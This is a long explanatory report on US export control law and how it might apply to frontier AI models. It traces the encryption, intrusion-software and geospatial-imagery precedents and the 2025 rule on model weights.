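# Whether the capabilities of frontier AI models should be export-controlled, and where the line should fall

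## How US export control law decides what is controlled

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave a country or reach foreigners. Governments use them mainly to keep rivals from getting weapons and civilian equipment that helps build or operate weapons. The American system developed around machine tools, chemicals, electronics and their technical drawings, all of which one party hands to another.

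Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, fit that pattern badly. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI mostly sells access to its models. The customer sends a request over the internet and gets back an answer, while the files that make up the model stay on servers the developer controls. Whether US export control law covers such a sale became a pressing question in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from accessing two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The answer depends on a few definitions, most of which predate the models.

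### Who writes the rules

The governing statute is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in August 2018 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. It obliges the President to control exports. The Secretary of Commerce carries out most of this duty by keeping a list of controlled items, requiring licences and creating exceptions, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency inside the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR deal mainly with "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. Other agencies handle related controls. For example, the State Department licenses most arms exports, and the Treasury runs economic sanctions.

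ECRA opens with a statement of policy, codified in the U.S. Code, and several of its provisions bear on AI. The government may use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". It may restrict items only to the extent necessary, either because they would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, or because the restriction would significantly further foreign policy. The purposes of the controls include preventing terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure. The last of these is closest to current worries about AI-assisted hacking. The statement also treats American leadership in science and technology as a matter of national security. Congress added that controls imposed by one country alone on widely available items "generally are less effective",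 and called for a system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely". Officials may use the power "only in furtherance of all of the objectives", although some of those objectives conflict.

The U.S. Code also requires the Secretary to set up a process for judging foreign availability, meaning whether a foreign item of comparable quality exists in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. ECRA has a separate procedure for emerging technologies, with its own criteria.

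Congress gave Commerce unusual procedural freedom. The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish a draft rule, invite comments and then defend the result in court, but Congress exempted nearly all work under ECRA from the act's rulemaking and judicial-review provisions. A company that objects to a control therefore lacks the usual statutory route to a judge, though it may argue that Commerce went beyond what ECRA allows or violated the Constitution. The President must still give two congressional committees advance notice of any amendment to the EAR.

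The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most sanctions, protects "informational materials", and that protection also limits export controls in some form. A cross-reference in ECRA bars Commerce from using ECRA to restrict items that the sanctions statute's exemptions protect. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 essay on the June order, instead treats the protection as a limit on sanctions law that the EAR lack. It is far less clear how much the protection would cover in the case of an AI model.

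### Commodities, software and technology

US export controls apply to items, and Congress defined an item as "a commodity, software, or technology". The Bureau of Industry and Security defines those three terms in *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR. A commodity is any "article, material, or supply except technology and software." Software is a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program is a sequence of instructions in, or convertible into, a form that a computer can execute. Technology is information "necessary for" the development, production, use or upkeep of an item.

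For export control, the legal question is whether an AI model, or some part of it, is an item of any kind. The answer doesn't depend on whether models are commodities in the everyday sense of traded goods, which people also ask. The legal definition of "commodity" excludes software and technology, so a model could fall outside it and still be an item that BIS may control.

If a company in Ohio makes a computer-controlled milling machine precise enough to cut parts for jet engines, the machine is a commodity and the program that controls its cutting head is software. The blueprints for building another machine are technology. So is the know-how an engineer passes on by word of mouth, since technology may be "in any tangible or intangible form". The glossary lists drawings, formulae, tables, manuals and what a visitor learns by looking.

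Technology is a broad category, but information that falls outside the definition is not subject to the EAR at all. Many entries on the control list also cover only technology that is "required" for a controlled product. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Production methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it to 400. Only D and E are "required" technology, because they alone are "peculiarly responsible" for crossing the threshold. These entries therefore don't cover knowledge that is also used to make the version below the threshold.

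### A licensing decision, step by step

The exporter usually works through the decision itself, and may ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a classification or an advisory opinion if it is unsure. It first determines whether the item is subject to the EAR. BIS's *Part 734* covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it now is. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of their value, or more than 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations. For some sensitive items, any amount is enough. Certain goods made abroad with American technology are covered even if they contain no American parts or material. An item that is subject to the EAR, as even an office chair in Ohio is, needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one.

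Next the exporter looks for the entry on the Commerce Control List that fits the item. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), whose first digit gives one of ten categories and whose letter gives one of five groups. Machine tools appear under 2B001, where 2 is the category for materials processing and B is the group for test, inspection and production equipment. Group D is software and group E is technology, so the milling machine's control program would fall under 2D and its blueprints under 2E, if they are listed at all.

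Measurements largely determine whether the machine fits its entry. For category 2, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses an international standard to define the "unidirectional positioning repeatability" of a machine tool's axis, which is roughly how closely the axis returns to the same position each time. A less precise machine can fall outside an entry that covers a more precise one. An item that fits no entry is labelled EAR99, and most EAR99 items can go to most buyers without a licence. BIS also has a temporary series of entries that it can use for a new kind of item while it decides on a permanent place.

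Third, the exporter checks the destination. Every list entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, nuclear non-proliferation, missile technology or anti-terrorism. The exporter looks up those reasons on the Country Chart, a table of countries against reasons, to see whether the destination requires a licence. The same milling machine may need a licence for China but not for a close ally.

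Then the exporter asks who will use the item and what for. BIS publishes lists of restricted buyers, of which the Entity List is the best known. It also restricts certain uses, including work on weapons of mass destruction, whoever the buyer is. Even an EAR99 item can need a licence because of its buyer or use. Failing to ask does not exempt the exporter, because "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS may infer it from a person's "willful avoidance of facts".

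An export that would otherwise need an individual licence can go ahead without one if it meets the conditions of a licence exception. There are exceptions for many encryption products and some cybersecurity tools, among others. An exporter that doesn't qualify for any exception must apply to BIS for a licence and wait for a decision.

### What counts as an export

These steps apply to a transfer, so the definition of a transfer matters as much as the list. BIS's first definition of an export is "An actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Shipping the milling machine to a customer in Munich is an export, and so is e-mailing that customer the machine's control program. If the customer then sends the machine to Brazil, the shipment is a reexport. If it sells the machine to another firm in Germany, the sale is an in-country transfer, meaning a change of end use or end user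 within one foreign country. All three can require a US licence.

A company can export something without sending it across a border. Under section 734.13 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, it does so when it shares technology or a program's source code, though not its object code, with a foreign person who is inside the country. This is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or in one of a few protected groups, such as refugees.

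Section 734.15 defines a release as visual or other "inspection by a foreign person" that reveals technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of either. Inspection counts only if it reveals the technology or code. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release.

Suppose the Ohio company employs an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa. If she studies the blueprints on a screen, the company has released technology to her, and it needs a licence if sending the blueprints to India would need one. The same rule applies to the control program's source code, but giving her only the compiled program is not a deemed export. Letting her run the milling machine is not one either, because deemed exports don't cover commodities. However, a colleague who explains to her how to build the machine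 may be releasing technology.

BIS has adapted parts of this scheme to computer networks. Sending or storing unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if it is protected by end-to-end encryption and the sender meets certain other conditions, and merely being able to access the encrypted version does not count as a release. But a person who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that this will lead to an unauthorised release, needs the same authorisation as for the underlying software or technology. Since December 2024, the EAR have also classified software licence keys under the same list entry as the software they unlock, though a customer who receives a licence key ordinarily has a copy of the program.

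### The exclusion for published material

Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so not subject to the EAR, once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example in a library, at an open conference or on a website. If the Ohio company posted its blueprints on the open internet, they would no longer be subject to the EAR, however useful they might be to a foreign arms maker.

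BIS has made exceptions to the rule that published material is not controlled for two named kinds of file, both of which do something when a machine reads them. Published encryption software stays controlled unless it meets certain extra conditions. Published files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver, also stay controlled.

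A related exclusion covers fundamental research that researchers intend to publish. It stops applying when a researcher or company decides to keep the results proprietary, as frontier developers normally do with their best models.

Among AI models, section 734.7 most clearly benefits open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download. The Harvard Law Review also finds "a plausible out" for Anthropic in the section, which it reads as covering widely disseminated software. That reading seems too broad, because the section's test is whether the software or technology itself is available, and a service can have millions of users while its files remain secret.

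### The is-informed letter

Most controls are published rules that bind everyone, but BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company at a time. Congress told Commerce to maintain a way of informing persons that they need a licence, "either individually by specific notice or through amendment to any regulation". The individual notice is called an is-informed letter because its recipient "is informed" of the new requirement.

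The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the "is-informed" letter in its *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024). Each letter specifies the items or activities that now need a licence, the policy BIS will follow in judging applications, and how to apply. The grounds for a letter include weapons of mass destruction, military end uses, and other activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The letter binds only its recipient, which faces the same administrative or criminal penalties for going ahead without a licence as for breaking any other licence requirement in the EAR. Unlike the is-informed letter, which creates a new legal duty, BIS's milder letters warn a company about suspicious customers and leave it to investigate.

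The letters are not public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a commentary on the June 2026 order, reports that Commerce has used them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, naming specific counterparties, and that they often come before broader public restrictions. Used this way, a letter stops a particular shipment while officials draft a rule.

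In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains the letter as a way to avoid the delay of notice-and-comment rulemaking. That is a fair description of practice, but ECRA already exempts BIS from any statutory duty to take comments. The letter spares BIS from drafting a rule that can apply to everybody, publishing it, and giving Congress the advance notice that an amendment would require. It also deprives outsiders of the chance to point out that a definition is too broad.

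### Weights, code and access to a running model

Applying these rules to AI requires knowing what a model consists of. Programmers write source code, the human-readable text of a program. A compiler turns it into object code, which computers run and people can barely read. The milling machine's control program exists in both forms, and the company would normally ship only the object code.

An AI model includes ordinary code, but its abilities lie mostly in its weights, the billions of numbers that an automated process adjusts during training until the model produces good answers. The weights and the architecture, the design that fixes how the numbers combine, make up the working model. Someone who stole the weights would not need to repeat the training. Rozenshtein writes that the weights let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of the model.

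Weights do not clearly fit either kind of code. They look like object code because nobody writes them or can read them as instructions, but as a table of numbers used by another program, they resemble information more than a program. Sending weights abroad would be an export under either classification, but showing them to a foreign employee in California can be a deemed export if they are technology and not if they are object code. When BIS wrote a control on model weights in 2025, it classified them as technology, under entry 4E091. Commerce announced the withdrawal of that rule in May 2025. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay still treat weights as technology, which is probably the better view, though neither can cite a court decision to support it.

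Most customers use the model through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one computer sends requests to another. The customer sends a prompt to the provider's servers, which run the model and send back its reply. The customer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

The Ohio company could do business in a similar way. Instead of selling milling machines, it could accept drawings from customers abroad, cut the parts in its own workshop and ship them. The parts would be exports, and some might need licences, but the machine, its software and its blueprints would still be in Ohio. An AI provider's answers are like those parts, except that a customer who collects enough answers can use them to train a rival model, a practice called distillation. A customer could not use engine parts to reproduce the milling machine that cut them. Lawyers now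 dispute whether answering a foreign user's prompt amounts to a release of the model.

### Three questions for every case

Governments have tried several times to apply export controls to code, models and the computers that run them. Each attempt raises three questions. The first is what is controlled, which could be a program, a set of weights, an answer or a chip. The second is what counts as a transfer, which is clear for a shipment or a download but harder to decide for a remote login or a reply to a prompt. The third is who sets the limit and by what test. Congress can set it in a statute, and BIS can set it in a public rule or in a letter to one company. The test may be measured performance, an amount of computing power, or an official's judgement that something is too dangerous to export.

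## Earlier controls on what code can do: encryption, intrusion and image-analysis software

The US government licensed exports of software based on what it could do long before frontier models existed. The three controls closest to a control on an AI capability covered encryption software, tools for breaking into computers, and software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. Each time, officials had to describe a capability precisely enough for exporters to recognise it, and decide what to do if foreigners could get the same thing elsewhere.

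### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the right key. Until late 1996 the State Department licensed exports of strong encryption as munitions, under the same statute and list as weapons. It wanted to protect intelligence-gathering. A State Department official explained that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign targets to keep information from the US government, in a statement reproduced in the Ninth Circuit appeals court's decision on the controls, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

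Encryption was easy to recognise, since a program either encrypts data or doesn't. Officials could also grade its strength by the length of the key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would get through every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but would need more than two years for 56 bits and almost 600 years for 64. Regulators could therefore set a threshold in bits, and exporters could check it against a product's specification, as they could with the positioning accuracy of a machine tool.

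It was less clear exactly what the rules covered. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that they covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output of fixed length that nobody can feasibly reverse. He wrote a program called Snuffle to show that such a function could be used to build an encryption system. The source code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so a user had to supply one and compile the result before the program could encrypt anything. When Bernstein asked whether he could publish his work, the State Department said he needed a licence for the code, for a paper describing the method, and for a set of instructions in plain English. It dropped its claim over the paper in June 1995, after he had sued.

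### The 1996 move to the Commerce Department

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton issued Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), which set the terms for moving export control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In an accompanying memorandum, reposted on a mailing list as *Clinton Issues Exec Order on Crypto Export* (1996), he explained the move by noting that civilians increasingly used encryption to protect their privacy and that the market for it mattered to the US economy.

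The order directed Commerce to control encryption software for its "functional capacity", not its "informational value", and not to treat it as "technology", the legal category for information. Earlier that year a federal judge had ruled that Bernstein's source code was speech, and the clause looks like a response to that ruling. A government has a better argument that it is not licensing speech if it restricts a program as a device for encrypting rather than as a text that explains encryption. BIS took the opposite course with model weights in 2025, when it classified them as technology.

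Clinton also determined that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable products "are or appear to be available" abroad, and that officials could not argue the point in public or in court without revealing secrets. The statute's provisions on foreign availability therefore did not apply to encryption. Commerce could still consider foreign products, but could not be required to.

The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, carried out the order in December. Its *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) required a licence for every destination except Canada, with exceptions that depended on key length. Mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could be released from the special encryption controls after a single review, which might take only seven days. Products with keys of up to 56 bits could be exported for two years if the manufacturer promised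 to develop products with "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The manufacturer had to renew this permission every six months by meeting milestones in a plan the bureau had approved. The government was therefore using the thresholds partly to bargain, offering companies a larger export market in return for products whose data it could read.

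The rule also widened the meaning of "export", for encryption software alone, to include posting code on a website that people abroad could reach, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. The exception that keeps published encryption software under control dates from the same rule. The bureau also restricted technical help to foreigners developing encryption products abroad, so the control covered a service as well as copies of a program.

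The Bureau of Export Administration allowed a book containing an encryption program's source code to be exported without a licence, but required one for a floppy disk with the same program. The bureau knew that a reader might scan the pages into a computer, and it reserved the right to control printed code later. The distinction spared officials from having to license books, but if the danger lay in what the program did, it is hard to see why the paper copy was harmless.

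### Source code in court

Bernstein extended his lawsuit to the Commerce rules, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying anything to the user. According to a declaration in the record, the National Security Agency recommended controlling encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does".

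The majority replied that cryptographers use source code to explain their methods to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The judges added that source code does nothing until someone compiles it, and they rejected the argument that some functionality removes the protection expression normally has. They held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the judges considered hardly a limit at all. The 90-day deadline for a decision did not apply if officials referred the application to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

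The majority called its holding narrow. It did not say that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. It objected to the licensing system's open-ended discretion and missing deadlines, which left room for a better-designed system. In dissent, Judge Nelson accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but he considered it "inherently a functional device" that most people want only for what it does. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own work, without striking them down for everyone.

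The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion in Bernstein's favor, so that opinion binds no court. Commerce relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial judge. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer told her the government would not enforce several parts of the new rules. She ended the case without deciding whether they were constitutional. Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, dates the end to July 2003 and attributes it to Bernstein's lack of standing, meaning he had not shown an injury the court could remedy. Other accounts say the dispute was not yet ripe for a decision.

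Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without one, but not an electronic version if it contained the controlled code. The trial court ruled against him, holding that encryption source code is too functional to count as protected speech. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

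The Sixth Circuit held that judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's interest in restricting it. Under the standard the court described, the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it "in a direct and material way". National security can outweigh free speech under this standard, but the court found that the record did not settle whether it did in this case. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new rules, including whether Junger could challenge them.

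The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* observes that such cases generally depended on whether a court saw the software as expressive or functional. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that the debates after the lawsuits settled that governments can control intangible code. This fairly describes practice, since encryption software has stayed on the control list, but the constitutional position is less settled. Neither appeals court upheld the controls on source code or ruled on code that only a machine can read. Model weights are further from expression than Snuffle was, because nobody can read them as instructions, so these two decisions offer them limited protection. Whether a model's answers are speech is a separate question.

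### Did the encryption controls fail?

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) dismantled most of the system that January. After one technical review, companies could sell encryption of any key length to businesses, individuals and other non-government buyers almost anywhere. They could begin shipping 30 days after filing a complete review request, unless the bureau told them otherwise. They could also sell "retail" products, which were widely available and needed little support from the seller, to foreign governments. Other sales to governments still required a licence, and restrictions remained on seven states that the US government accused of supporting terrorism.

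The Bureau of Export Administration released mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from the special encryption controls once it had reviewed them. This followed a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of items to control. Programmers could post open-source encryption code if they e-mailed the bureau a copy or the web address. In October 2000 the bureau's second *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the waiting period and the distinction between government and other buyers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

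People often cite this history as proof that controls on software fail, and much of it supports them. The government wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad and to move the market towards key recovery. Three years after the Commerce rule, it let companies sell strong encryption to most of the world without any promise of key recovery, partly because foreign products were available. Clinton would hardly have needed to set aside the statutory provisions if those products had posed no problem. By January 2000 American companies were also worried that the European Union would free its trade in encryption, and the Bureau of Export Administration promised not to leave them at a disadvantage. Snuffle gives another reason to doubt software controls, because a control on a mathematical method does little to stop anyone who can reproduce it from a few pages of text.

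The opposing view is that the controls usefully delayed the spread of strong encryption. The Ninth Circuit described the government's interest as "halting or slowing" the spread of secure encryption, and an intelligence agency benefits from every year in which its targets use weak products. A skilled programmer abroad could get strong encryption, but most people use whatever comes with the software they buy. The companies that sold such software were easy to find, had legal advice and risked losing their licences. The controls also discouraged researchers. Bernstein spent years trying to publish a short program, and the court found ample evidence that some people in the field had begun to censor themselves for fear of harming later licence applications.

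This evidence shows that the controls made strong encryption harder to obtain abroad, but it doesn't measure how long they delayed its adoption. That would require an estimate of how quickly foreigners would have adopted strong encryption without the controls. Adoption might have been slow anyway, because most people had little reason to encrypt anything before they began to bank and shop online. The controls probably caused some delay, particularly in mass-market products, but its length is unknown. They also left ordinary users less secure, since a 40-bit product protected a foreign company's trade secrets as poorly as a foreign army's messages.

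Some of the encryption controls survived. The 2000 rules kept a technical review before sale, some reporting afterwards, and licences for many sales to foreign governments. The US government could no longer keep strong encryption from the rest of the world, but it still learned what American companies were selling. The controls had the most effect where a few companies supplied everybody, and the least where people could copy or rewrite the code. A frontier model whose weights stay secret is more like the first case, and an open-weight model is more like the second.

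### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement had 41 member states in 2015. The members revise its control lists once a year by consensus, and each then puts the changes into its own law. In December 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed adding the new entries to the EAR.

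The definition of intrusion software describes what a program does to the computer it enters. The software must be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. A note to the definition excludes some ordinary tools, such as the debuggers programmers use to find faults in their code.

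The list covers systems and software "specially designed" or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. For example, a company might sell a police force a console that builds spyware, plants it on a suspect's phone and collects the stolen messages. The console needs a licence, but the list has no entry for the spyware on the phone.

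The controls cover the console used to operate intrusion software but not the intrusion software itself, probably because the latter ends up on its victims' machines. If it were controlled, a traveller with an infected laptop could be exporting it, as could a bank that sent a sample to a foreign antivirus company. The console is a product with a seller, a buyer and a contract that a licensing office can review.

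Another entry undid much of this restraint by covering "technology" required for developing intrusion software, which the Bureau of Industry and Security said included proprietary research on computer vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them. The bureau also confirmed that the entries for tools covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses. Exports to any country but Canada would need a licence, with almost no exceptions. By default, officials would deny licences for anything that included or supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

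Defenders need this kind of knowledge. Under the proposal, a researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to send a German company a working demonstration of a flaw in its product. Explaining the attack to a foreign colleague in the same office could have counted as a deemed export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the proposal drew almost 300 comments. Many commenters objected that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that they would burden legitimate security work with licence requirements, and that the control on technology could cripple research.

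BIS concluded that it could not fix the problem by redrafting its own rule, because the wording came from Wassenaar. The United States renegotiated the wording with the other members in 2016 and 2017 and won three changes. The entries for tools now refer to "command and control", which describes attackers' products more accurately than the original terms did. A note excludes technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. Another excludes products that only provide basic software updates.

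BIS published its final version of the controls, formally an interim rule, in October 2021. They took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision, according to *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies send these tools to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, countries that Washington lists as supporters of terrorism, or government buyers in a longer list of countries. It also excludes many private buyers in countries that raise national security concerns or are under a US arms embargo, though private buyers there can still get the tools for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

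The exception also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool to affect a computer system without its owner's authorisation. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker may run the same program and take the same steps, but the tester has the client's permission. A description of the program cannot capture that difference, so the Bureau of Industry and Security kept a broad technical definition and made much of the control depend on the buyer and the intended use. This works reasonably well for a vendor that can question each of its customers.

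BIS expected the rule to have little effect. In 2020, American companies made 980 shipments, worth about $39 million, under the existing list entries that the rule amended. Only 120 of these, worth less than $2 million, went to the countries where private buyers would face restrictions. BIS had no shipment figures for the new entries and could only estimate.

Foreign availability was less of a problem than it had been for encryption, because Wassenaar members had agreed to control the same tools. But states outside the group, including China, had not, and the exclusion for published software still let a company post a whole attack tool online without a licence. The words "specially designed" also limit the entries, so a general-purpose language model that can write an exploit would be hard to fit under them, even if it were better at the job than any listed product.

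### Software that trains networks to read images

In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled one kind of AI software directly. *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export certain programs anywhere except Canada. These programs train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, to find objects in geospatial imagery and in point clouds, which are sets of measured points in space.

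A program had to do four things to fall under the control:

- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples and counterexamples
- adjust the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on the examples and counterexamples
- use the trained network to find the objects in new images by matching their rotational patterns

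A program that did only three of these was outside the control. An engineer could therefore check quickly whether a product was covered, without judging how dangerous it was. This precision also made the control easy to avoid. A developer could remove the graphical interface, or recognise objects by some method other than matching rotational patterns, and still sell a useful product to a foreign intelligence service. Braverman and Wong (2020), in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*, warned that even this narrow wording covered some software for civilian self-driving vehicles.

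BIS put the software in 0Y521, a temporary series of entries it had created in 2012. The Y stands for any of the five group letters, so this software became 0D521. Commerce can add an item only if the Defense and State Departments agree that it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies the control. The classification lasts a year, after which the item becomes EAR99 unless BIS extends the classification or moves the item to a permanent entry.

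This procedure allowed BIS to act quickly. The geospatial control took effect on the day it was published, and BIS asked for comments afterwards. The risk was that a mistake would take effect before anyone could point it out. With the intrusion entries, BIS learned from comments on a draft that the entries would have restricted people who repair security flaws. The geospatial control's narrow criteria and expiry date limited the harm a mistake could do.

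Under the 0Y521 series, BIS did not have to show that other countries lacked such software, but the US government had to propose the control to the relevant multilateral group, in this case Wassenaar. Until the other members agreed, a foreign competitor could sell an equivalent program freely. BIS extended the control more than once. Its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) called the software an emerging technology, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software* gives 5 January 2023 as the last day of the new term. The software spent three years in a temporary category, which suggests that the United States had not persuaded its partners.

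It is unclear whether the control continued after that date. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, checked for updates in June 2026, still includes the entry. But the same table lists an epoxy whose control was due to end in November 2016, so the listing is weak evidence that the control is still in force.

The four criteria describe software that both trains a model and uses it. If a company had trained a network with the controlled software and exported only the network, that export would probably have fallen outside the entry, since a trained network has no interface for choosing examples and does not train anything. Yet a foreign buyer who only wanted to find vehicles in satellite pictures would have needed only the trained network.

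## Drawing the line at model weights: the 2025 US rule and China's 2026 draft

In January 2025 BIS added model weights to its control list, with a threshold measured in computing operations. In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed limits, one of which uses the same number. The US rule and the Chinese proposal both cover copies of a model but not the answers it gives, and both use published figures that a developer could check for itself.

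### Why BIS chose the weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, begins with the risks of more capable models. Officials from across the government had concluded that such models would help people without specialist training develop weapons of mass destruction, and would also support hacking, mass surveillance and military operations. For example, the bureau said a model trained on chemical or biological data could give a novice protocols and troubleshooting help. The bureau relied on 2024 assessments by the intelligence community and the Department of Homeland Security, which were largely forecasts, so the rule was a precaution.

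BIS also had a practical reason to control weights in particular. Model architectures and supporting code are often public, and a competitor may find secret ones much easier to work out than training a new model. The weights are the most expensive part to produce, and a thief can copy them and send them anywhere at once, whereas a smuggler has to move physical chips. BIS restricted both weights and chips because a rival that cannot get a finished model may try to buy the chips to train one.

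The rule required a licence to export controlled weights to any country, including allies. BIS reasoned that storing a model anywhere abroad raises the risk of theft, and it pointed to reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. It also saw drawbacks in being too strict, because foreign companies might find uses for the models that American ones would miss, and American developers might need to keep copies abroad to serve their customers there well. BIS therefore planned to judge applications by the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security measures, and it created exceptions for low-risk recipients.

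### What entry 4E091 covered

The new entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition. Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need nearly four months to reach the threshold. President Biden had used the same number in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs to the government.

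BIS left out open-weight models. It also left out closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, since a licence requirement achieves little if a foreign buyer can download something better for free. Clinton had faced the same problem with encryption and set aside the law on foreign availability. BIS instead used availability to decide which models to control. This was a version of the incremental-risk test, under which a government controls a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already obtain.

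The comparison with open models probably made little difference at first. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the strongest open-weight models of the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well below the threshold. As open models improved, however, the effective limit would have risen. A Chinese developer could have helped to free American closed models from the control by publishing a better open model. Somebody would also have had to decide which of two models was more powerful, and they couldn't have relied on operation counts, because a well-trained small model can beat a larger one.

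The control applied to some weights that had never been in the United States. BIS already applied the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and it extended that rule to weights that a foreign company trained on advanced chips covered by US controls. Most chips suitable for training a frontier model depended on American technology, so a developer in Abu Dhabi might have needed a US licence to send its own model to a data centre in another country.

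Licence exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) let companies from close partners receive controlled weights and chips without a licence. The list had 18 foreign members, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The recipient, its headquarters and its ultimate parent company all had to be in listed countries. An American developer could have used the exception to copy its weights to an Irish company's data centre in Dublin, but not if the company belonged to a group based in Dubai. Chip buyers using the exception had to promise, among other things, not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model that 4E091 would cover, so the 10^26 threshold applied to the use of chips as well as the export of weights.

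BIS wanted the rule to depend on where the weights and large chip clusters physically were, so that ordinary customers abroad could keep using the most advanced models through applications and APIs, on which it placed "no new restrictions". A provider that keeps the weights can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses those powers once it hands the weights over. Although the policy was clear enough, the phrase "no new restrictions" left existing law unchanged, so it doesn't settle whether an answer sent abroad might already be an export.

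### Withdrawn before it applied

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. In May, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule. It objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that faced tighter limits on chips than the closest US allies did.

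The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded it and confirmed that BIS had never enforced it. The document also restricts chips for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

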